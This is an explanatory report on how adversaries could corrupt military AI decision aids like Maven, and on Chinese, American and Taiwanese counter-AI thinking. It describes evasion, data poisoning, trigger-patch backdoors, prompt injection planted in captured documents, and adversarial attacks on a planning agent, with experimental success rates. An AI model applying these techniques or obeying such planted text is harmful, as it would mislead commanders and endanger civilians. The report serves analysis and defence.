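# Attacks on military decision-support systems as a cause of command error

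## How computer aids advise commanders and where they can be misled

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and offers a commander assessments, targets or plans. A person still formally makes the decision. Staffs use these systems mostly to find and rank targets, and increasingly for logistics. An adversary who corrupts the software or the information it uses may lead a commander to a wrong decision without deceiving the commander directly.

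The idea of computer decision support dates from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early systems relied on intricate decision trees, and developers have since moved from hand-crafted rules to models that learn patterns from large volumes of data. This change matters for security because an engineer can check hand-written rules line by line, but no one person could review all the examples that shape a trained model's behaviour.

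Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Since the 1980s, for example, operators have been able to set the Aegis air-defence system on US warships to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting*. A decision-support system leaves the order to a person, so the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

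The gap between advice and action can still be narrow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define the modern systems by six functions: they take in data of all kinds, generate insights for each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps in carrying out a decision, share their store of knowledge, and connect directly to other military systems. Direct connection removes the need for retyping, which is slow and produces mistakes but also made someone look at each figure before passing it on.

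### The Maven Smart System

Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from the US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in a *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such video for tiny anomalies. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over.

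*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is the fullest public description of Maven. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and on considerably more since. They include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The user works from a map. Computer-vision models label possible targets in the imagery and put a yellow box around each. The user can pick one, compare the aircraft or guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result through the same sensors. A separate algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions in plain English and help analysts develop courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its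 commander.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley said they range from forward-deployed operators to the President. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*); Defense Department officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Stanley told a cybersecurity summit in Washington (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO has a version, and Poland has announced a purchase (Defence24, *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence*).

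The heaviest use so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Stanley told the conference that Harper covered that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

### From sensor to decision

Attacks on these systems can be grouped by their effect. An integrity attack makes the system give wrong answers while it seems to work. For example, the map might show an empty road where an armoured column is moving. An availability attack makes the system slow, overloaded or unusable, so the map might stop updating an hour before an assault. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven types of attack on AI and links them to these two effects and to a third, the leaking of secrets, which bears less directly on a commander's decisions.

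An adversary's first opportunity to mislead a computer aid is the scene that a satellite observes. Netting and dummy vehicles are old ways to alter that scene. Evasion, a newer method, changes what a trained model is shown so that its output is wrong. For example, the crew of a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood might cover the launcher with panels whose pattern leads the model to classify it as a farm lorry. The attacker only has to control what is under the satellite and needs no access to any American computer.

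The image then travels over radio and cable links into storage, where it joins data from other sources. At this stage an adversary can alter a file or spoof a signal, which means sending a false signal that the receiver takes as real. For example, a transmitter on shore can broadcast the position of a frigate that does not exist, and the frigate appears on the staff's map. Each additional source gives an adversary another place to interfere. Decision-support systems can also ingest social media and information that the military buys from commercial suppliers, and Stanley told Congress that Maven's teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. That speed helps a headquarters at war, but it leaves little time to establish the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has altered it.

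A model then examines the image. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses algorithms that can pick out missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in satellite pictures. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that once an algorithm has processed an image, the results appear in Maven for everyone on the staff in real time. A mistake by the model therefore reaches the imagery specialist and the artillery officer at the same time.

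An adversary can prepare such a mistake long beforehand. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or the stored material it draws on. If someone adds several hundred photographs of launchers labelled "crane" to the training set, the model may learn to overlook launchers. A backdoor is a hidden fault, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen signal is present. A model with one might find every launcher in its acceptance tests but miss those with a certain mark on the roof in war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which such hidden behaviour survived standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it. This evidence comes from experiments, not from any fielded military system. The supply chain does, however, give an intruder many possible points of entry. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that at least 21 private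 companies took part in developing the 18th Airborne Corps's version of Maven.

The system then combines the detection with its other information about the location. This process, called data fusion, joins reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a system combines intercepted talk between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement. The analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Fusion gives some protection against deception, because radio intercepts can contradict a false image. But the comparison is less reliable when the sources are not independent, because three reports that all go back to one invented post will look like three separate confirmations.

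Language models can also be attacked at this stage through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a document left for the enemy to capture might contain a line directing any program that summarises it to leave out a particular brigade. Maven has a tool for analysing documents that users upload, and no staff could read 6 million pages a day to look for such a line. The models also come from outside the military. When CSIS described the system, Anthropic's Claude supplied its language functions, although the Pentagon had by then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed agreements with several of its competitors.

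The system then uses the fused picture to recommend a plan. It pairs the launcher with a weapon and an aircraft that can reach it, and revises the pairing when something changes. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station, and the system returns a revised plan with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. These recommendations depend as much on data about one's own side as on data about the enemy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a missile that only certain pilots may fire. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the system, it cannot determine whether an available aircraft is suitable. A false entry in a squadron's records could therefore remove a sound plan from the list, and the commander would never learn that it had been possible. Such an entry would be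 one error among many, since the Army's routine reports on ammunition and fuel already have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

Decision-support systems run on computers and communications links, which an adversary can jam, overload or destroy. One attack catalogued by Kiribuchi and colleagues exhausts a model's computing resources with inputs chosen because they take a lot of computation to process. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the early days of Epic Fury, but didn't say whether the strikes affected Maven. Chinese theorists of what they call counter-AI warfare list computing power as a target, along with data and algorithms.

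Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a human formally authorises force, but object that the system has by then settled which options the human sees and how they look. People also tend to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should have raised doubt, which is called automation bias, and haste makes checking harder. Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped in 2024 to reach a thousand decisions an hour with Maven, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. The 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell had about twenty people, so if they split that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In 2026 the U.S. Army set out to develop a standard eight-hour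 course for operators.

Once the human approves, Maven can automatically pass the target data and the fire order to the artillery, along with any remaining errors.

### Why a wrong answer is harder to notice than no answer

When a screen freezes, the staff notice and can turn to radios and paper maps, and the commander can at least allow for the missing information. But a map with one false symbol looks normal, so the staff go on trusting it.

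A confidence level does not help much, because AI classifiers can report wrong classifications with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn. Staff may also discover an error late or never, since they assess strike damage largely through the same sensors and software that nominated the target. If the system misses a launcher, it does not flag it, so analysts have no reason to look there again.

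An attack on a decision-support system can be mistaken for an honest error. Commanders have made grave mistakes with no hostile software involved, including the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. An investigator who finds that a building was misidentified will therefore first suspect outdated data or a tired analyst. Soldiers do catch faulty models. Probasco recounts how members of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. But that fault appeared in everyday work, and a backdoor that affects a handful of vehicles on one day of the war would give soldiers nothing to notice beforehand.

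Sources disagree on whether systems like Maven make such errors more or less likely to slip through. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, because it makes the human check of each label quick and straightforward. Previously, analysts moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and one of Project Maven's founders estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list better awareness of the battlefield among the expected benefits, but less time spent on cross-checking among the risks. The best-known evidence in Maven's favour is that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about twenty people, matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in Iraq in 2003. This comparison measures output and staffing, but not how often the twenty people caught wrong labels, which is what the claim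 of undiminished rigour depends on.

The head of the agency that analyses US satellite imagery announced that from June 2026 Maven would send commanders some intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). No human would help prepare or send it, so no one would check it before it reached commanders.

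Integrity attacks have a drawback for the attacker too. An attacker who poisons a model on a classified network may have no way to find out whether the poisoning worked, and would be rash to rely on it when launching an offensive. The destruction of a data centre is easier to confirm because the attacker can photograph the damage.

### Cognitive attack and classic deception

Broadly, a cognitive attack is an attempt to change what opponents believe or how they reason, either directly or through the tools they rely on. The boundaries of the idea are unsettled, so the US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that people confuse it with information warfare, cyberwarfare and influence operations.

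In *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing and colleagues (2026) define cognitive warfare by its target, human decision-making, and would judge its success by whether the opponent makes later or worse decisions. A cyber operation instead targets networks and systems, and may cripple a network without affecting anyone's judgement. On this view, corrupting Maven to mislead its users would be a cyber operation in its means and a cognitive attack in its purpose.

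Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, use the term more loosely. They write about a whole environment of beliefs, social relationships and information flows, which keeps changing while a headquarters works through its decision. The side whose understanding keeps pace has the advantage. A commander can fall behind even with no false data in the system, because a picture that was accurate yesterday is now out of date. The definition in *Defining Cognitive Warfare* is more useful for judging attacks on decision aids, since an investigator can at least use it to look for a particular decision that went wrong and a reason why.

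Classic military deception uses dummy tanks, false radio traffic or planted documents to mislead the commander and staff, so the deceiver has to build a story that a suspicious officer will believe. An attack on the decision aid can work without one. The panels on the launcher can look absurd to a person as long as the model misclassifies what lies beneath them, because the commander sees only the model's label. A corrupted model can also give the same wrong answer to every unit that uses it, while a deceiver using a ruse has to convince each headquarters separately. However, the attacker needs to know something about the model or its data, and that knowledge goes out of date. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors revised their software in 90-day cycles, so a pattern that defeats one version may fail against the next.

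In practice the two methods overlap. A good enough decoy deceives both the model and the analyst who checks the image. A false report in the open press can reach a commander both directly and as a source behind the software's assessment, which will then seem to confirm the report. Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe that operators more readily accept output that fits their expectations. An adversary who has spent months persuading a staff that the attack will come from the north therefore needs less effort to deceive them with a falsified map.

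## Chinese military writing on counter-AI warfare

On 20 May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie on fighting an enemy that relies on AI. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) summarises their argument that adversaries such as the United States will depend heavily on AI in future wars, and that China's armed forces should therefore prepare to disrupt those systems as well as adopt their own. Chinese officers call such operations counter-AI warfare. The PLA divides counter-AI warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), an article on the news site Defense One.

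### Data, algorithms and computing power

Attacks on data include poisoning and evasion, and they target radar and heat sensors as well as cameras. Defense One mentions coatings and transmitters that copy the profile of a different vehicle, including its engine vibration. The attacks are intended to make a commander misidentify a target.

Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model turns data into an answer. The attacker may craft inputs that confuse the model, or tamper with its "reward" signal, the score some AI systems use to learn which actions succeed. The system then wastes time on fruitless searches. For example, a program that directs drones might keep sending them back to an empty valley because each visit raises its score. Many systems use such a score only in training, so tampering with it would do most harm to a system that keeps learning in the field.

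Attacks on computing power are availability attacks, meant to make the commander decide late or without the decision aid. Chinese authors distinguish "hard kill", meaning physical and cyber strikes on data centres and communications links, from "soft kill", which floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and ties up the computers that must sort through it. Iran's 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf were hard kill in this sense. In a 2024 study, PLA researchers used "soft kill" more broadly, for data pollution, backdoors and inputs designed to fool a model.

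Kang and Li recommend attacking data, algorithms and computing power together as the most reliable way to "break intelligence". A headquarters can often recover from one kind of attack. It can check a false report against other sources if its computers still work, and its engineers can retrain a damaged model if they have clean data. It can do neither if all three fail at once. But false data only mislead staff who trust the system, and a missile strike on the data centre gives them good reason to doubt it.

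The list of targets matches what Chinese authors think makes their own forces strong. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an earlier American study, found that these authors stress data, algorithms and computing power as the basis of "intelligent warfare", in which AI is used in every military task. As early as January 2019, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in *PLA Daily* that the emphasis in war was moving from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition", according to The Washington Times (2019). Later commentary gives planners more practical advice, such as studying how an enemy's algorithms reach decisions and then manoeuvring in ways the algorithms were not trained to handle.

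The target list that Defense One gives does not include decision-support systems as a separate item. The Chinese term for them, "auxiliary decision-making system", appears in a more hopeful context in *PLA Daily*, where Li Jiyong predicted in May 2020 that infantry commanders would use such systems to calculate the size and mix of force to send. Reading counter-AI warfare as a doctrine for causing command error therefore requires some inference, but only a little, because the effects Chinese military writers want, misidentified targets and clogged decisions, reach an American commander mainly through software like Maven.

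Essays in *PLA Daily* have some official standing, but they aren't orders. The newspaper's editors check that its contents agree with military and party positions, according to the translator of Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with humans). The newspaper's column on intelligent warfare had run more than 70 pieces by April 2023, and no army could turn them all into policy. Rong and Hu's essay, for example, led to no visible follow-up. There is more reason to take counter-AI warfare seriously because the same ideas recur in research papers, in training and in what Chinese companies sell.

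### Paralysing a system and misleading its commander

According to the Pentagon, China's guiding theory of war is probably "system destruction warfare". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes this as paralysing an opponent by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as communications networks, sensors and command systems. Similarly, losing a few substations can black out a region even if its power stations still work. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, calls for the PLA to use AI to find an opponent's weak points.

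Decision-support systems are an obvious target under this theory, because a system like Maven connects so many data sources and weapons that damage to it would spread widely. An integrity attack fits the theory as well as bombing does, since it disrupts the enemy's operations until the enemy notices it.

Chinese authors also write about attacking the mind directly. They define the cognitive domain as the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning behind decisions. Cognitive domain operations, the PLA's main concept for fighting in it, range from wearing down public morale to influencing the choices of a country's leaders. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida 2020), a Japanese study of PLA views on military AI, notes that some Chinese authors expect the battlefield to extend into the cognitive domain of national leaders and commanders. They also expect AI and human commanders to make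 decisions together. If both happen, an attacker could influence commanders by corrupting the AI they work with.

Analysts disagree about how central the human mind is to Chinese military plans. *New Tech, New Concepts*, by Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, treats intelligent warfare as a concept built around human cognition, through which Beijing means to gain control of Taiwan without a conventional war. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers. They found a more technical interest in using AI to improve the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, by sending data faster and combining information from land, sea and air. Because the RAND review draws on a broad sample of recent writing, it is probably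 the better guide to what most PLA authors work on, though Takagi could still be right about what the leadership ultimately wants.

### The Zhurihe exercise

In a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red Force used decoys to draw fire from the Blue Force, which revealed the positions of Blue's guns. Blue fired on what it took to be Red's artillery, and plumes rose from batteries it seemed to have destroyed. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units. The Red commander explained afterwards that Red had placed decoy guns on the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops.

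The deception wasted Blue's shells and, more seriously, exposed Blue to enemy fire when it shot at a false target. A commander with no targets on the screen would have kept the guns silent and hidden.

How much AI contributed to the result is unknown. Defense One describes Blue's targeting as "AI-assisted", but does not give the date of the exercise or say which program Blue used, how it classified the decoys, or whether officers checked its output. Decoys have long fooled human gunners, and a gun's flash and noise reveal its position whether or not AI chose the target. To show that AI made Blue easier to deceive, the PLA would have had to run the same exercise against a staff without it. The exercise is good evidence that Chinese troops practise deceiving an opponent who uses computer aids, but weak evidence about the effect of those aids.

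Chinese troops also train to see through such tricks. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed "real and fake targets" into a drill, so that pilots had to tell them apart. In 2024 researchers published a method that could let an unmanned underwater vehicle ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. A *People's Daily* article of 1 January 2026, summarised by Chinascope, describes decoys that draw an opponent's fire while real forces exploit the gaps, and says that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from experiment into use.

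Chinese companies sell much of the equipment that counter-AI warfare would require. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles, with remote-controlled moving parts. Huaqin Technology makes camouflage that hides a vehicle from radar, infrared sensors and the eye. Other firms, including Tencent Cloud, sell software that tests AI models for weaknesses and blocks tainted data. They market it as protection, but finding weaknesses in one's own models also teaches something about how to attack other people's. Sales catalogues do not show how well these products deceive current American models, which would have to be tested by experiment.

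### Worries about the PLA's own aids

PLA authors want decision aids partly because they think war has become too fast for unaided judgement. *PLA Daily* (2021) put the time from observing a target to acting on it at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to zero for drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The newspaper called decisions based only on a commander's experience slow and dull. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 strengthened the case for decision aids. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported on a *PLA Daily* commentary which said that AI had for the first time taken part in the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to assessment, and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

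The same newspaper has warned for years that these aids can fail. Xu and Yang (2020), in *管控好智能化风险*, an essay on controlling the risks of AI in war, write that armies routinely break into each other's systems and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to being fed toxic data. They add that several AI systems on one battlefield may reach conflicting interpretations, which makes accidents more likely, and that faster decisions increase the temptation to strike first. They expect countries to press ahead anyway, because no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and both end up worse off.

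On the same newspaper page, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang complained that computer wargames, which staffs use to try out plans, had become less useful as they became more automatic. A program, they argued, can only handle the aspects of a problem that its designers set up in advance. They noted that the most famous successful games, such as those before Pearl Harbor, took place before computers were available. They proposed letting the computer work out movement and energy consumption and leaving command decisions and battle damage to people. Hu and Wang were worried about honest error, but an enemy can also mislead such a program, without touching its code, by doing something the designers left out.

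In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders can slide into "technology dependency" and so amplify any bias in the data behind a model. It proposed adding deception to simulations and holding wargames in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from the machine. Later commentary added that instructors should watch for when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why. Newer guidance on how units collect, label and track data addresses the problem in the data itself, since a record of where each item came from makes planted items easier to find.

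Such training has to correct two opposite faults. Morris and colleagues report that many PLA officers still rely on intuition and experience over data, while some rely too heavily on automated systems. A course that teaches the first group to trust automated systems may make the second rely on them even more. Officers also do harm when they overrule a correct recommendation, and a wargame that always contains a trick may teach them suspicion more than judgement.

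Senior figures share some of the caution. Lieutenant General He Lei urged tight limits on wartime AI in 2024 and insisted that humans keep the power of life and death. Hu Xiaofeng, the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, wrote the essay on artificial general intelligence with Rong Ming. They warn of an "artificial intelligence fog" on top of the usual uncertainty of war, and fear that precise predictions will make leaders overconfident. In the RAND review, Wang and colleagues write that many PLA decision-makers are starting to see major obstacles to integrating AI, and that integration may create weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

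### What the PLA asks companies to build

Purchasing documents are more concrete than essays. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many of these concern decision aids. The PLA wants software that tracks world events on a map, using news reports, commercial suppliers and government sources, and that forecasts social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One request is for a program that predicts how certain kinds of event will develop. Another is meant to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events".

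For targeting, the PLA asks for programs that combine satellite images, radar and video, and programs that recognise people under camouflage. It also wants a single system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many armies are buying such tools, but Probasco and colleagues see a particular motive in China, where the leadership distrusts its officers' judgement. That motive could make deception more damaging, because officers will need some courage to overrule a system bought out of distrust of their judgement.

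Reliance on open sources creates a further weakness. The requests often specify large-scale collection from the web, where anyone can publish. An adversary who wanted to mislead a Chinese forecast of unrest in a city could post false reports of unrest online, without breaking into a military network. Shipping data carry a similar risk. Many requests call for software that learns the normal pattern of sea traffic from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their own position, course and speed. Enough false broadcasts could distort the learned pattern, causing the software to flag a harmless convoy or miss an unusual one.

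The PLA evidently sees part of the danger. In one request, it seeks a system to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI), with four detection models and three sets of test data. In another, it seeks a system to make deepfakes, with a library of samples collected in at least ten languages. But software that detects swapped faces will not catch a genuine video with a false date or a false written statement.

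These documents show what parts of the PLA were willing to pay for. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. They don't show which products worked or entered service. The collection contains no secret documents, and none of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is for a way to corrupt an enemy's AI model. The PLA may keep such work secret, or may not be buying it. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings because the requests are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually. A language model also did much of the sorting and translation, although the researchers compared the relevant translations with the Chinese text.

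There is strong evidence about the decision aids China wants for its own commanders, but weaker evidence about its plans to attack other countries' aids. The evidence about those plans consists mostly of essays, research papers, exercises and sales material. Together, these show an intention and some preparation, but not a tested capability against a system like Maven.

### American and Taiwanese proposals to corrupt Chinese AI

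C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes much the same thing from the American side. The opinion piece, by Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" based on the foil strips that British aircraft dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The modern equivalent would be misleading text, spread widely enough that Chinese language models absorb it. De Caro also suggests giving weapons names that mislead searches, and argues that misleading text can reach even networks cut off from the internet when their owners update them with online material.

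Other parts of the plan correspond to the Chinese "hard kill". De Caro identifies the cooling pumps and power supplies of data centres as targets, and describes microwave weapons that can burn out a drone's electronics at about three miles. De Caro suggests that AI developers could also become targets, as Iranian nuclear scientists did. The plan also relies on a political argument that teams working under dogma build its blind spots into their software, and that Xi Jinping's hurry to modernise may add more. This is speculation, and de Caro's only AI example is an American one, the image generator Google launched in 2024, which drew Black Nazi soldiers.

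The proposal includes no tests and no discussion of the law. Its naming scheme looks weak. A confusing name may defeat a keyword search, but a language model can use the surrounding words to work out what the name refers to, and an analyst with a satellite photograph of the aircraft does not need the name. Flooding the web with false material could work better, but American models and the commercial products that American forces buy learn from the same web. Probasco and colleagues recommend a narrower response, with investment in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. That would give Chinese satellites false information without adding it to the data everyone else uses.

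The idea also appears in American military journals. An article from NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a competition to use analytical software in operations and to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics". The article states that this competition is already under way and speeding up.

Chang's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, a study of Chinese wargaming in a Taiwanese navy journal, discusses two PLA decision systems whose names translate roughly as "War Skull" and "Prophet". Chang says they can fill in missing parts of a battlefield picture. Taiwan's navy plans to survive an attack partly by hiding its forces, and a program that can guess where the hidden ships are would undo much of that plan. Chang therefore urges the navy to develop data pollution and tactical decoys against Chinese AI. The study also recommends that Taiwan build its own AI platform and combine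 it with mission command, under which junior commanders know the aim and choose their own means.

A program that estimates where hidden ships are presumably relies on how such ships have behaved before, so Taiwan could try to mislead it by changing how its ships move in peacetime. This would be expensive and would hurt training, because crews would have to sail to places they never plan to use in war, often enough for the Chinese software to learn the pattern. Decoys cost less and don't have to be used until the fighting starts, but the PLA is already asking its suppliers for software that can detect camouflage.

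## Experiments on image recognition and planning agents

Chinese military authors recommend corrupting the data behind an opponent's AI. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried this on software that recognises military vehicles. They had to corrupt a large share of the training data, and even then the effect was uneven. Few military image collections are public, so the team built a small one from online sources, with 1,456 pictures and 2,438 vehicles, each labelled as a civilian car, a military truck or a tank.

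### Poisoned pictures of vehicles

The researchers tried to plant a backdoor. They pasted a small patterned square into some of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They then trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object-detection programs, on the altered collection. If the attack worked, the program would report trucks wherever the square appeared, whatever the vehicles were. In war, an enemy might fix such a square to a tank or a building.

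The attack succeeded in at most 10 percent of attempts with 20 percent of the training pictures poisoned, at most 39.4 percent with 30 percent poisoned, and at most 52.2 percent with 40 percent poisoned. In the most successful case, the program's score on clean pictures, which combines how many vehicles it finds with how often it labels them correctly, fell from 94.2 to 71.5 percent. An ordinary acceptance test would reveal a drop that large. The attack would also take a lot of work, since 20 percent of MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images on which many developers train their models, is 65,600 images.

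The square had less effect than even the 52.2 percent figure suggests, because the spoiled models also mistook other vehicles for trucks in pictures without the square, often at a similar or higher rate. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors. The models had become less accurate, but the square did not reliably trigger the mistake.

The same method had done better on two large civilian collections, where its inventors reached 48.5 and 75.7 percent with 30 percent of the data poisoned, so the small size of the military set may partly explain the result. Stealthier attacks leave the labels correct, alter only the pixels and need far fewer poisoned pictures, but they work against programs that give a whole image a single label. Liezenga and colleagues expect a much greater danger if someone adapts them to programs that pick out several objects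 in a scene.

As a defence, the team built a detector, also called AutoDetect, that looks for pasted squares without knowing their appearance in advance. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs reconstructs ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar patterns badly, so AutoDetect measures the error in each small region and flags the picture if the largest error is unusually high. On the military pictures it scored 0.941 on a standard measure, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. A rival method scored 0.902. On everyday photographs, several methods that factories use to spot faulty products did no better than guessing.

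Half the pictures in these tests were poisoned, which makes the detector look more convenient than it would be in use. On one civilian collection, it classified 95 percent of pictures correctly. If it missed 5 percent of poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean ones, then in a set of 10,000 pictures with 100 poisoned, it would flag about 95 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. Checking those 590 pictures by eye would be tedious but much quicker than checking all 10,000.

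AutoDetect performed close to chance when the square measured 10 pixels a side in images 320 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small squares matter, yet the 39.4 percent success rate came from a square of that size. They also pasted all the squares in digitally and used mostly pictures taken from the ground, so the study does not show how a painted panel would look from a drone.

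### A planning agent in a simulated battle

A program that plans has to make many choices in a row. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on one such program in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The work, by Purdue University and the US Army's research laboratory, came before language models took over much of the research on military planning, but it still shows unusually clearly how a planner goes wrong.

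The planner was trained through reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour over many games to raise its score. One version played about 134,000 games. The score rose by ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and fell by ten for each friendly unit lost. Army specialists designed the first map, where the planner's Blue force had to cross a dry riverbed and defeat a defending Red force. The planner also earned points for crossing on this map. Blue defended Fort Irwin in California on the second map. At each step, the planner received a picture of the map and 287 numbers describing the units. It then ordered each group, such as the tanks or the aircraft, either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine sectors.

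The attacker altered the picture and the numbers before they reached the planner. The attacker used the planner's internal workings to compute small changes that would steer it away from the order it would otherwise have preferred. In most cases, even slight changes cut the median score steeply. On the riverbed map, the planner sent Blue's troops to sectors with no enemy or moved them back and forth around one spot, and Red destroyed them. Blue's aircraft, which were crucial to winning, ended with an average of 2 percent of their health. At Fort Irwin, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map instead of pursuing the enemy. Blue's casualties hardly rose because it avoided most of the fighting, but Red ended with far more health than it did without the attack.

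The method drove the planner away from its preferred order but did not let the attacker choose where Blue went, so the empty sectors were a by-product. Luring a brigade into one particular valley would be harder, and this experiment did not address it. The results of small changes also varied widely from game to game, and larger changes were easier to see.

The one planner that resisted the attack had learned the riverbed map poorly and scored well below the others even without an attack. A better planner resisted in much the same way when Dabholkar and colleagues stopped its training early. Both gave nearly the same orders when their inputs were slightly altered, so an attacker had little to exploit. Undertraining is not a good way to make a planner secure, since a program that responds little to its inputs will also miss real changes on the battlefield. But the results suggest that training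 for a high score can make a planner more sensitive to false detail, and that an army should test for this sensitivity separately.

### How errors accumulate in a plan

A planning agent's mistake affects its later decisions, whereas an image-recognition model's mistake on one photograph does not affect how it classifies the next. Once tanks have driven to the wrong sector, the planner has to choose its next order from a worse position, perhaps one that was rare in its training, and the aircraft that depended on the tanks are exposed.

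Repetition also makes a planner more likely to err, but it gives image recognition software more chances to identify a target. If a planner has a 2 percent chance of giving a wrong order at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through 50 steps without one is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. By contrast, a RAND Corporation study of attacks on military image recognition calculated that if a disguise fooled the software in 99 percent of video frames, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That calculation favors the defender, because successive frames look alike and a disguise that works in one will probably work in the next. Even so, a tracker can miss most frames and still work, but a planner must avoid giving a wrong order at a bad moment.

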